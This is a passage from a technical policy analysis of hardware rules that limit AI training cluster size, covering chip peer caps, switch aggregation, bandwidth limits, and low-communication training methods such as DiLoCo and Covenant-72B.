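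Inspected pods reveal the most about the building but very little about the model. Scher and Thiergart see the model's privacy as one of the main advantages of pods, because the regulator doesn't need access to the algorithms, weights or training data. Still, a government might object more to foreign inspectors in its datacenters than to a signed message containing a single number.

A guarantee processor does its checking next to the chip, and the sensitive data can stay there. The owner receives a signed certificate that the chip followed the rule and can choose whether to show it to anyone. Users would have to trust that the processor contained no hidden means of surveillance or control, so Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing its design and checking randomly selected chips against that design.

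### Laws and products in 2026

According to Ansari, no chip enforced a bandwidth limit of this kind as of April 2026. The laws and policies that Ansari reviews in the United States, the European Union and Britain set thresholds for training computation or chip performance, or rely on voluntary cooperation. None limits how many peers a chip may have. The only official document Ansari connects with a limit on traffic outside a pod is the Commerce Department's request for comment.

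CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft US bill on the security of datacenter AI chips. The bill would exclude consumer hardware and prohibit any feature that could disable a chip's functions without due process. A fixed set would probably satisfy that condition, since the buyer would know the limit when buying the chip. A cap that a regulator could lower afterwards might not, unless the owner had a chance to object first.

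## Checking the rule against switches, relays and multi-hop networks

Data can pass from chip to chip in several hops, so a cluster can be very large even if each chip has a strict limit on its peers.

### How far a few peers reach

Suppose each chip may have at most d peers. The first chip has d of them. Each of those has already used one place on the first chip, so it can bring in at most d − 1 new chips, and each of those can bring in another d − 1. The number of chips within h hops, including the first, is at most

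1 + d × (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(h−1))

With eight peers per chip and up to five hops between chips, a cluster can contain as many as 1 + 8 × 2,801 = 22,409 chips, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

| Peers per chip | Within 1 hop | Within 2 hops | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 37 | 187 | 4,687 |
| 8 | 9 | 65 | 457 | 22,409 |
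| 11 | 12 | 122 | 1,222 | 122,222 |
| 127 | 128 | 16,130 | about 2 million | about 32 billion |

These are maximums, and real networks reach fewer chips because different routes often lead to the same one. But nothing in the rule limits the number of hops, so any cap of two or more allows a cluster of any size. With two peers each, 16,384 chips could form a ring. An all-reduce around it would take 32,766 hops, which at 6 microseconds per hop adds only about 0.2 seconds of delay. (A model too large for one chip would need more peers than this, since its chips also have to exchange activations or partial results.)

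### Google's torus networks

Google's TPU clusters are large networks of this kind. In a three-dimensional torus, the chips form a grid, and each one links to six neighbours, two along each axis. The last chip in each row links back to the first, so no chip is at an edge. Chips forward data meant for other chips.

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists slices of the seventh-generation system from four chips to 9,216. Every slice of 64 chips or more is a full torus, so each chip has six neighbours whatever the slice's size. Smaller slices are incomplete grids, in which some chips have fewer neighbours.

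*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two versions of the chip. TPU 8t, for training, extends the torus to 9,600 chips. TPU 8i, mainly for running models, uses a different topology called Boardfly. Four chips form a ring on a tray, eight trays link to each other to form a group, and optical switches link up to 36 groups to each other. Each tray has 16 outside links, an average of four per chip. Each chip also has two links in the ring, so the average total is again six.

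What changes is the distance. The farthest chip in a torus is half of each ring away, so in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 the longest route is

4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

Boardfly connects the same 1,024 chips with at most seven hops between any two. According to the formula, with six links per chip, at least one pair must be five or more hops apart.

| System | Chips | Links per chip | Hops to the farthest chip |
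|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| Ironwood, 8 × 8 × 16 | 1,024 | 6 | 16 |
| Ironwood, 16 × 24 × 24 | 9,216 | 6 | 32 |
| TPU 8t, 20 × 20 × 24 | 9,600 | 6 | 32 |
| TPU 8i, Boardfly | 1,024 | 6 | 7 |

(Google gives only the total number of chips for the two largest systems. The shapes in the table are ones that fit.)

Operators can enlarge a torus without changing the chips. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this in its fourth-generation system, where optical switches connect cubes of 64 chips and the operator sets the connections at the start of a large job. Suppose an operator joins two separate cubes into one torus of 128 chips. Half of the chips in each cube would keep the same six neighbours, and the other half would swap one neighbour for a chip in the other cube. Every chip would still have six neighbours, so counting them would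 not reveal the change, but checking their identities would reveal it in half of the chips.

The optical switches also limit cluster size. Each cube uses two ports on every switch, so switches with 128 ports can join at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. But this limit depends on the wiring. Feng and colleagues propose arranging the same kind of switch in rows and columns, which would connect 102,400 chips in nodes of 25, typically with two to four hops between nodes.

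A strict peer cap makes training only slightly less efficient for the most common kinds of parallelism. Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022) point out in *HammingMesh* that training traffic is shaped like a torus. Each chip has a position in its tensor group, its pipeline and its set of replicas, and it exchanges data along one of these dimensions at a time. In their simulations of networks of about 16,000 accelerators, a two-dimensional torus, with four neighbours per chip, reached 91% of the best possible all-reduce speed at an estimated equipment cost of $39.5 million. A fat tree with full speed between all chips reached nearly 100%, at an estimated $680 million.

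The torus achieved about 1% of the chips' link bandwidth on all-to-all traffic, compared with 99% for the fat tree. A low peer cap would therefore mostly burden mixture-of-experts models, which rely on this traffic, and developers could respond by choosing a different model design.

The torus is only the innermost network, and a cap on its links would not affect the networks beyond it. Each Ironwood chip has a 100 Gbit/s connection to the datacenter network, and every four chips share a host processor. For TPU 8t, Gupta and Mugazambi describe a scale-out network that links more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 of the largest tori, and software that can combine over a million chips in one training cluster.

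### Switches and servers that add up gradients

Some switches reduce the number of peers further by doing the addition in an all-reduce themselves, a technique called in-network aggregation. *In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in a large network. Each chip sends its list of gradients to the nearest switch in a tree of switches. Each switch adds up the lists it receives and sends the sum to the switch above. The top switch computes the total and sends it back down. Every chip sends its list once and receives the total once, however many chips the tree contains.

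Developers have good reasons to let switches combine data even with no rule to avoid. A ring all-reduce makes each chip send nearly twice as much data as it would with switches doing the arithmetic. In one example that Hoefler and colleagues model, switches cut the time for 8 gibibytes of gradients from 352 to 151 milliseconds. Nvidia already sells this technology as SHARP. The InfiniBand version does the arithmetic as fast as data arrives, according to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026). *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) describes the NVLink version, in which a GPU requests its part of the list and gets back one answer that combines the values from the whole group.

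In the Llama layout, each GPU had 11 peers. If InfiniBand switches summed the gradients, each GPU would no longer need its two neighbours in the gradient ring, leaving nine peers. If NVLink switches also combined the partial results in each tensor group, only the two pipeline neighbours would remain. A cap of two accelerator peers would then allow the entire job of 16,384 GPUs.

Summing data inside switches may not become standard across whole datacenters soon. Each switch can hold only a limited number of trees, and rounding errors build up when switches pass along sums in the low-precision number formats that AI chips use. Sending more precise sums takes extra bandwidth, which can cancel the savings. Hoefler and colleagues expect wider use to start with systems that need only one switch.

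But an ordinary server can do the same job. Scher and Thiergart discuss a "parameter server", which collects gradients from every pod, averages them and returns the result. They assume the server could be anywhere outside the monitored datacenter. Each pod then needs only one outside contact. The server doesn't need an accelerator, so a rule that counts accelerators wouldn't count it.

### Peer caps and closed groups

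To limit the whole cluster, a rule needs one more condition: if chip A may exchange data with B, and B with C, then A may also exchange data with C. The chips then form closed groups, with no permitted path from one group to another. A chip with at most d permitted partners belongs to a group of at most

d + 1

chips, regardless of the number of hops. With a cap of 127, for example, a closed group contains at most 128 chips. Without the extra condition, the same cap allows 16,130 chips within two hops.

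A fixed set meets this condition, and so does an adjustable cap if the chips accept only peers with identical lists. The members don't all need direct links to each other, so a closed group of 128 could still use a torus with six neighbours per chip.

The limit holds only if every path out of the group obeys the rule. For an Ironwood chip, those paths are the six torus links, the datacenter network and the connection to the host. Storage also counts as a path, because two groups that read and write the same files can share gradients without being peers. TPU 8t chips can exchange data directly with a storage system.

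The host is still the hardest path to control. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a chip could send data through the host to chips in another group. This route would be slower than a direct link, and they suggest adding delay to the host connection to discourage its use further.

Adding delay to messages sent through the host would probably help less than limiting the amount of data that leaves through it. A delay of several milliseconds per message would make tensor parallelism over this path impractical, because tensor parallelism sends many small messages, but it would hardly affect one large transfer of gradients. The gradients for Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes each, come to 810 gigabytes, or 6.3 gigabytes per chip in a pod of 128. Even at a tenth of the 128 gigabytes per second that PCIe can carry on an H100, a chip could send its share to the host in half a second.

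### A few compromised devices as a bridge

A closed group also depends on every member obeying the rule. O'Gara and colleagues are concerned that an attacker could divide a job among supposedly separate clusters and compromise a few devices to carry averaged gradients between them. If tampering with each device is expensive, this would be much cheaper than defeating a mechanism that forces the attacker to tamper with every chip.

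The number of compromised devices could be small because a pod of 128 H100s can hold a complete replica of the Llama model. The heavy traffic between chips in a replica then stays inside the pod, and only the gradients have to leave it. Xu and colleagues estimate that a 60-day training run would need 145 such pods, or 18,560 GPUs. One compromised device per pod would be 145 devices, less than 1% of the total.

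Each device would have to carry a lot of data. Over one 400 Gbit/s link, sending the 810 gigabytes takes

(810 × 8) / 400 = 16.2 seconds

A training step in the Llama run took about 6.2 seconds. If the pods exchanged gradients after every step and waited for the transfer to finish, each step would take 22.4 seconds and training would take 3.6 times as long. But with three links per pod, the transfer would take less time than the original 6.2-second step.

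Low-communication training would reduce the burden much further. If the pods exchanged data only every 100 steps, the transfer would take

16.2 / (100 × 6.2) = 2.6%

of the computing time. This assumes that data can travel in both directions at once. If each pod had to finish sending before it received anything, the figure would be about 5%.

A central server could also handle the load. It would receive a total of 117 terabytes from 145 pods in each exchange, but four 400 Gbit/s links would be enough if the pods took turns over those 100 steps. One slow link per pod is therefore a serious weakness for any rule that only restricts which chips are peers.

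Larger pods make the problem worse because the attacker needs fewer bridges. With 1,024 chips per pod, the same job would need only 19. The job might also be hard to notice from outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts that regulators could reliably detect a training job that a developer has split into pieces, so it expects fixed sets to offer only modest, near-term benefits.

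### Signed lists, switches and outward bandwidth

Signed membership lists are the simplest way to handle multi-hop networks. They prevent an operator from enlarging a group just by changing cables or resetting optical switches. The lists could build on Petrie and Aarne's encrypted clusters.

Keys and a membership list do not prevent a compromised member chip from passing data on. The chip has a genuine key and is on the list, so the other members will send it their gradients and cannot track the data after that. The list also does not cover the host or the storage system, which need separate limits.

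Applying the same rule to switches, with signed lists of the devices on their ports, would address in-network aggregation. In a tree, each switch would also need reliable information from the switches below it. A fairly simple way to count the chips would be for every chip to send the number 1 along with its gradients. The switches would add up the 1s too, giving the number of chips that contributed.

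This count would be exact only if no device in the tree were compromised. A compromised chip could send a whole pod's gradients and still count as one chip. The count would also cover only one operation, which in the Llama layout might include 128 of the 16,384 chips.

Hoefler and colleagues, in their work on in-network operations, say that secure switches would need memory for encryption keys and would have to help replace them, which creates new vulnerabilities. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a device add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could keep the keys out of the switches, but it currently works best with integers, and training mostly uses other number formats. None of this would apply to a parameter server outside the datacenter.

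A cap on all outward bandwidth applies whether the other end is a chip, a switch, a server or a storage system, so adding relays doesn't get around it. Five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. At the 1 Mbit/s that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration, sending 810 gigabytes out of a pod would take 75 days.

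If each chip enforces its own share of the cap, a compromised chip can ignore the limit and become a bridge between pods. Separate equipment at the pod's edge would still limit that chip's traffic, so an attacker would have to defeat the equipment or find another way out of the pod. Even a perfectly enforced cap works only if training needs to send more data between pods than the cap allows.

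## Checking the rule against training over slower links

Developers can train models over far slower links than they normally use if they change their training methods. A mild test of this came in 2022, when US export controls led Nvidia to sell chips with slower links in China. Since then, several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links in a datacenter.

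### The 2022 export rule and Nvidia's slower chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its definition, published in the Federal Register, required a chip to meet two conditions. The chip's total transfer rate to and from other chips, excluding memory, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. Its processing score, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

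Nvidia could therefore keep selling a chip as powerful as the A100 if it slowed the links, as it did with the A800. The Express Tribune cites a Chinese distributor's specifications, which list the A800's chip-to-chip rate as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600, so a limit that customers could undo in software would not have been enough. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the threshold. A manufacturer can evidently sell AI chips with a permanent limit on link speed, although the A800's limit did not restrict how many chips a customer could connect.

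The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, had its link speed cut more deeply. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes the hardware behind one of its models, puts the H800's NVLink speed at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Adding 128 for a PCIe connection like the H100's gives 528, still under the threshold.

### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

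DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In practice, NVLink carried about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, and each GPU's 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand NIC carried about 40 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers made four main changes to suit this hardware.

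The training run did not use tensor parallelism, because that method depends on very fast links inside the server. Instead, it divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the model's experts over groups of 64 GPUs, each spanning eight servers.

This moved so much traffic onto InfiniBand that the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing. To avoid the wait, DeepSeek developed a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends so that a GPU can compute for one batch while it exchanges data for another. The schedule overlaps almost all of the expert and pipeline traffic with computation, but it requires keeping two copies of the parameters.

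DeepSeek also changed the model itself. Each piece of text goes to eight of 256 specialised experts, which could be in eight different servers, so the engineers limited the choice to experts in at most four servers. Text crosses InfiniBand once for each server and then travels over NVLink to the right GPUs, so the limit can halve the InfiniBand traffic. Finally, they sent the data to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic again.

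All this took up to 20 of the processing units on each GPU, which had to manage communication instead of training the model. DeepSeek still trained a leading model of its time on the slower chips, but it had full-speed InfiniBand between servers. The run is therefore evidence about slower links inside a server, not about a severe limit between pods.

### Why the 2023 rule dropped link speed

The Commerce Department had abandoned the link-speed condition before DeepSeek published these results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced its removal in October 2023, citing public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effects. The new rule in the Federal Register explains that some chips below the old thresholds were nearly as useful for training AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown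 University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the very condition that the department removed. (One of the department's replies to public comments claims that the rule keeps the condition, but the new criteria don't include it.)

Under the new criteria, a processing score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip, whatever its link speed. A score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip had a high "performance density", meaning a high score for its size. The department added the density test so that buyers couldn't get the same total power by combining many smaller chips.

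Cutting link speed by a third or a half is far too mild for a cluster-size rule. The limit also applied to the wrong traffic. It slowed communication inside a server, which a pod rule would leave alone, but did not slow the links between servers.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Ordinary data parallelism would be far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. Each exchange of 32-bit gradients would take about eight days, and training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years in total.

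The exchanges don't have to happen after every step, though. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the low-communication method on which most later work builds. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model. A site could be a datacenter, a server or one pod.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. For these "inner" steps it uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
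3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting model. It uses momentum, which adds part of the previous updates so that changes in a consistent direction build up.
6. Every site takes the resulting model and begins again.

Without momentum, the outer step is

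new model = old model − α × (average difference)

where α controls the size of the update. Suppose the model had only one parameter, with a starting value of 10, and that after the inner steps one site had moved it to 8 and another to 9. The differences are 2 and 1, and their average is 1.5. With α equal to 1, both sites continue from 8.5.

Each exchange is as large as an exchange of ordinary gradients, but exchanges happen H times less often. Douillard and colleagues trained a model across eight sites and found that it performed as well as a normally trained one while using 500 times less communication. Epoch AI, however, describes the result as a small reduction in performance.

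DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to normal training. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models isn't necessarily a good model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested the method with nanochat, a small open-source system for building a chatbot. DiLoCo kept up with normal training during the main phase but did worse after fine-tuning, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions. A small drop in quality during the main phase could therefore understate the drop in the finished model.

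### Compressing and streaming the updates

Developers can also make each exchange smaller. If S is the size of the full update and c is the factor by which they compress it, the average amount each site sends per training step is

S / (H × c)

One way to compress an update is quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the update four times smaller, and going to 4 bits makes it eight times smaller. (Epoch AI gives savings of two to four times, which would be right for a starting point of 16 bits.)

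Sparsification reduces traffic further because each site sends only the largest changes in its update. The site stores the rest locally and adds it to its next update, so small changes reach the other sites once they have built up. This correction, called error feedback, lets developers leave out most of an update without losing most of the information.

A method called SparseLoCo combines all of these ideas with DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the settings they used to train a large model. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the compression relative to 32-bit numbers was

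c = (4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

Streaming is meant to keep chips from sitting idle during an exchange. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time and continue training while the data is on its way. This spreads the traffic out, so a slower link can carry it. According to Epoch AI, streaming, DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers together cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism. This total already includes DiLoCo's contribution, so it should not be multiplied by DiLoCo's 500.

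| Method | Reduction in communication | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 500 steps between exchanges | 500 times | An exchange after every step |
| 8-bit numbers | 4 times | 32-bit numbers |
| 4-bit numbers | 8 times | 32-bit numbers |
| SparseLoCo's compression | 146 times | 32-bit numbers |
| Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 100 times | Ordinary data parallelism |
| Compressed momentum | Up to 16 times | DiLoCo |

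The last row comes from *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, in which sites exchange only the fast-changing part of the optimiser's momentum.

All of these methods assume that each site can hold a full copy of the model. If it can't, several sites have to share one copy and pass activations between them. This communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the computation. Pluralis Research has also compressed activations by a factor of up to 100, according to Epoch AI.

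### Models trained over the internet

The largest published model trained with a DiLoCo-style method is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026). It has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 sites contributed at a time, up to a maximum of 20, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run. A validator program tested their updates to filter out useless or dishonest ones.

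The sites trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were computing for about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters from Prime Intellect. It was trained at up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, with 38 minutes of training between exchanges that took more than eight minutes.

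The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, are too slow for an exchange that takes 70 seconds. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, and each of 20 sites has to download the other 19, or about 38 gigabytes. At the stated speeds, the upload and download would take about 12 minutes. The times fit if the speeds are in megabytes, not megabits, per second, which would make the links eight times faster. On links with the stated speeds, the GPUs would probably have been computing for only about 60% of the time, unless they trained during the exchange.

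The resulting model compares fairly well with models that other developers trained in ordinary datacenters. The table shows its scores on three common tests and those of two earlier models trained over the internet. The scores for Consilience are for the first version released by its developer, the company Nous Research.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where trained | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
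|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Datacenter | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Datacenter | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

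Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 after training on little more than half as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data, so better data probably explains part of the result. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. A fair test would require training the same model on the same data in a datacenter, and nobody has published one at this size. Consilience, one of the older models, scored about what guessing would achieve on MMLU, a test with four options per question.

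Pluralis Research used a different approach and much weaker hardware to train Pluralis-8B, which it released in July. *Agora* (2026) describes the model, which has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, and they joined and left throughout the run. Each held only one stage of the model, so no participant ever had all of it. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

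Google DeepMind is developing these methods for a different purpose. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant datacenters. Rahman explains that the sites work independently and that the outer step goes ahead once enough of them have reported, so one broken or slow site doesn't hold up the others. The same run can also mix different kinds of chip. These features would also make it easier to split a job among pods.

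### The loss from adding more sites

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. To reach Meta's scale, a developer would need either much larger sites or many more of them, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a developer with N sites needs

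1.5^(log₈ N)

times as much computation to get an equally good model. For 10,000 sites, the answer is about six. In the earlier example of 145 pods with 128 GPUs each, it would be about 2.6. With 19 pods of 1,024 GPUs, it would be only 1.8, so larger pods would reduce this penalty as well as the number of links between pods.

These figures are a long extrapolation from a handful of small experiments. The penalty seems to shrink as models get larger, because copies of a large model drift apart less, so it could be lower than estimated for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

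### Rahman's simulation

Rahman combines these losses in a simulation of a developer who wants to train a large model while keeping every site too small for regulators to notice. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, its internet connection runs at 100 Mbit/s, and training can take up to two years. The share of the computation that does useful work is

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

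The four factors, each a number between 0 and 1, account for infrequent exchanges, compression of updates, drift between copies, and compression of activations when several sites share one copy. Infrequent exchanges waste 2–10% of the computation, and compression of updates wastes about 1%. Drift between copies is usually the largest loss and can waste 10–85%.

A further correction is needed because small sites lack the memory for very large models, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than is efficient. "Quality-adjusted" computation is the amount that a normal datacenter would need to train an equally good model of the ideal size.

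| Target (operations) | Sites | Chips | Useful share (η) | Quality-adjusted operations | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

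Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every compute threshold that governments have set or researchers have proposed. That is true of the raw totals, but the quality-adjusted column is less alarming. The hardware in the last row costs 124 times as much as that for 10^25 operations, while the quality-adjusted total is only about three times as large. Most of that gap is there before the correction for memory, since even the raw total is only ten times as large. The correction then shrinks the gain by another factor of about three, because the model in the last row has 180 billion parameters and trains on about 51 times as much text as is efficient for its size. (Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate cases, since developers often train small models on extra text deliberately to make them cheaper to run.)

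This memory limit might not help a cluster-size rule. A pod of 128 H100s has eight times the computing power of Rahman's sites and can hold a complete copy of Llama 3.1 405B, so its owner wouldn't have to use a smaller model.

The simulation also shows how slow the links must be to make a real difference. The cheapest hardware for 10^25 operations costs the following amounts.

| Internet speed at each site | Sites | Hardware cost |
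|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

Cutting the link speed from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s makes the hardware 2.4 times as expensive, and cutting it again to 10 Mbit/s makes it 91 times as expensive. Somewhere below 30 Mbit/s, sites this small can no longer exchange updates for a whole model fast enough, so the simulation splits the model between pairs of sites instead. Delay makes almost no difference at any of these speeds, just as it hardly affects large transfers through the host.

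Rahman nonetheless ranks bandwidth caps among the weakest defences, because a developer can buy a faster internet connection and regulators can't inspect every broadband customer. This objection concerns public internet access and doesn't apply to a cap in the pod's own hardware, which would hold however fast the building's connection was. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) draw the same distinction in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and their prototype of such a limit includes a small DiLoCo run as a test.

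The exact figures are uncertain. Rahman based the main factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. More pessimistic assumptions about compressed activations cut the quality-adjusted total for 2,000 sites by about half. The simulation also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs and can keep the project secret for long enough. But it mostly uses existing methods, which have improved quickly. Rahman originally assumed that developers could compress updates by a factor of 16, then raised the figure to 150 after the Covenant-72B results.

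### Why frontier developers still build fast networks

Even if training works over the internet, the largest developers spend heavily on fast networks because training over slow links costs more. In Rahman's simulation, training at 100 Mbit/s costs about three times as much as training in one place, and the gap grows with the size of the job. A single large site is also easier to maintain and recovers more easily from broken chips. Companies that can afford an efficient datacenter therefore have little reason to train over slow links.

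Epoch AI doubts that models trained over the internet will catch up with frontier models in training computation this decade. In December 2025, the largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models overall. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would need about five and a half years to catch up if both trends held.

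Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible at frontier scale, but thinks a shortage of chips, rather than bandwidth, will hold back volunteers and small companies. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research. At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI also cites the equipment behind Bitcoin, which is worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of one of today's largest AI datacenters.

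Unlike these volunteers, a large developer subject to a cluster-size rule would already own thousands of chips, in pods that might stand side by side in one building, and its engineers could control all of them. The rule would also remove the cheaper option of one large cluster. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore reassuring about amateurs, but it is weak evidence about whether a slow link between pods would stop a company with a strong reason to train anyway.

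### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

The methods so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the best answers more likely.

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is writing answers, which chips can do without exchanging gradients. Each site needs only a copy of the model and sends back text. At two bytes per token, a million tokens come to 2 megabytes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copy is often two to five updates old, so sites can keep working while they download a newer one.

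Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest reinforcement learning run of its kind. More than 800 machines generated answers for a model with 32 billion parameters, using four times as much computation as the machines that did the training. But the company went back to a single cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

The main traffic is the new version of the model, which the training site has to send to all the others. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of INTELLECT-2's size takes up 64 gigabytes. Sending it once would take about 85 minutes at 100 Mbit/s or about six days at 1 Mbit/s, and a storage service could then distribute copies to the other sites. A very low cap could therefore slow reinforcement learning too, but a cap just low enough to prevent pretraining might not. The pods that write answers would also be hard to tell apart from pods that serve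 customers, because both run a finished model and send out text.

### The largest reduction in a full training run

Covenant-72B provides the best evidence of how far developers can cut communication and still get a capable model. Its sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. Compared with sending a full list of 32-bit gradients after every step, each site sent

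30 × 146 ≈ 4,400

times less data. Compared with 16-bit gradients, which many developers use, the saving is about 2,200 times.

The saving on downloads was much smaller. In ordinary training, a site can receive one finished total after each step, but each Covenant site had to download a separate update from each of the 19 others. With all 20 sites taking part, it received about

4,400 / 19 ≈ 230

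times less data than if it had downloaded a full 32-bit total every step. This saving shrinks as more sites join. With 147 sites, the 146 compressed updates would together be as large as one uncompressed total, and only the 30-step interval would still save anything. A server could combine the updates and compress the result again, but Lidin and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence for the 4,400-fold reduction in data sent therefore comes from a model with 72 billion parameters trained across at most 20 sites. Nobody has shown the same reduction for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If the same compression worked there, each update would be about 11 gigabytes, and a pod limited to the 1 Mbit/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest would need about a day to send it.

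## Setting the pod size and bandwidth limit, and testing them

Scher and Thiergart based their illustrative bandwidth cap of 1 Mbit/s on estimates of the traffic a pod needs to help train Llama 3.1 405B and to run the finished model. Ordinary training needs over a million times as much traffic as inference. However, low-communication training could remove most of that difference, and the busier inference pods of 2026 remove much of the rest.

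### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 H100s, which is how many chips held one replica of the model during most of Meta's training run. The finished model fits on far fewer chips, but serving it efficiently may take about 128.

For training, they assumed that the pods combine their gradients through a central server after each step. At two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step, the traffic in each direction is

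(405 × 10^9 × 2) / 6.2 = 131 gigabytes per second

(Meta's four-byte gradients would double this.)

For inference, a pod exchanges only text with the outside. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. For 128 GPUs, that comes to

(5,000 / 16) × 128 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

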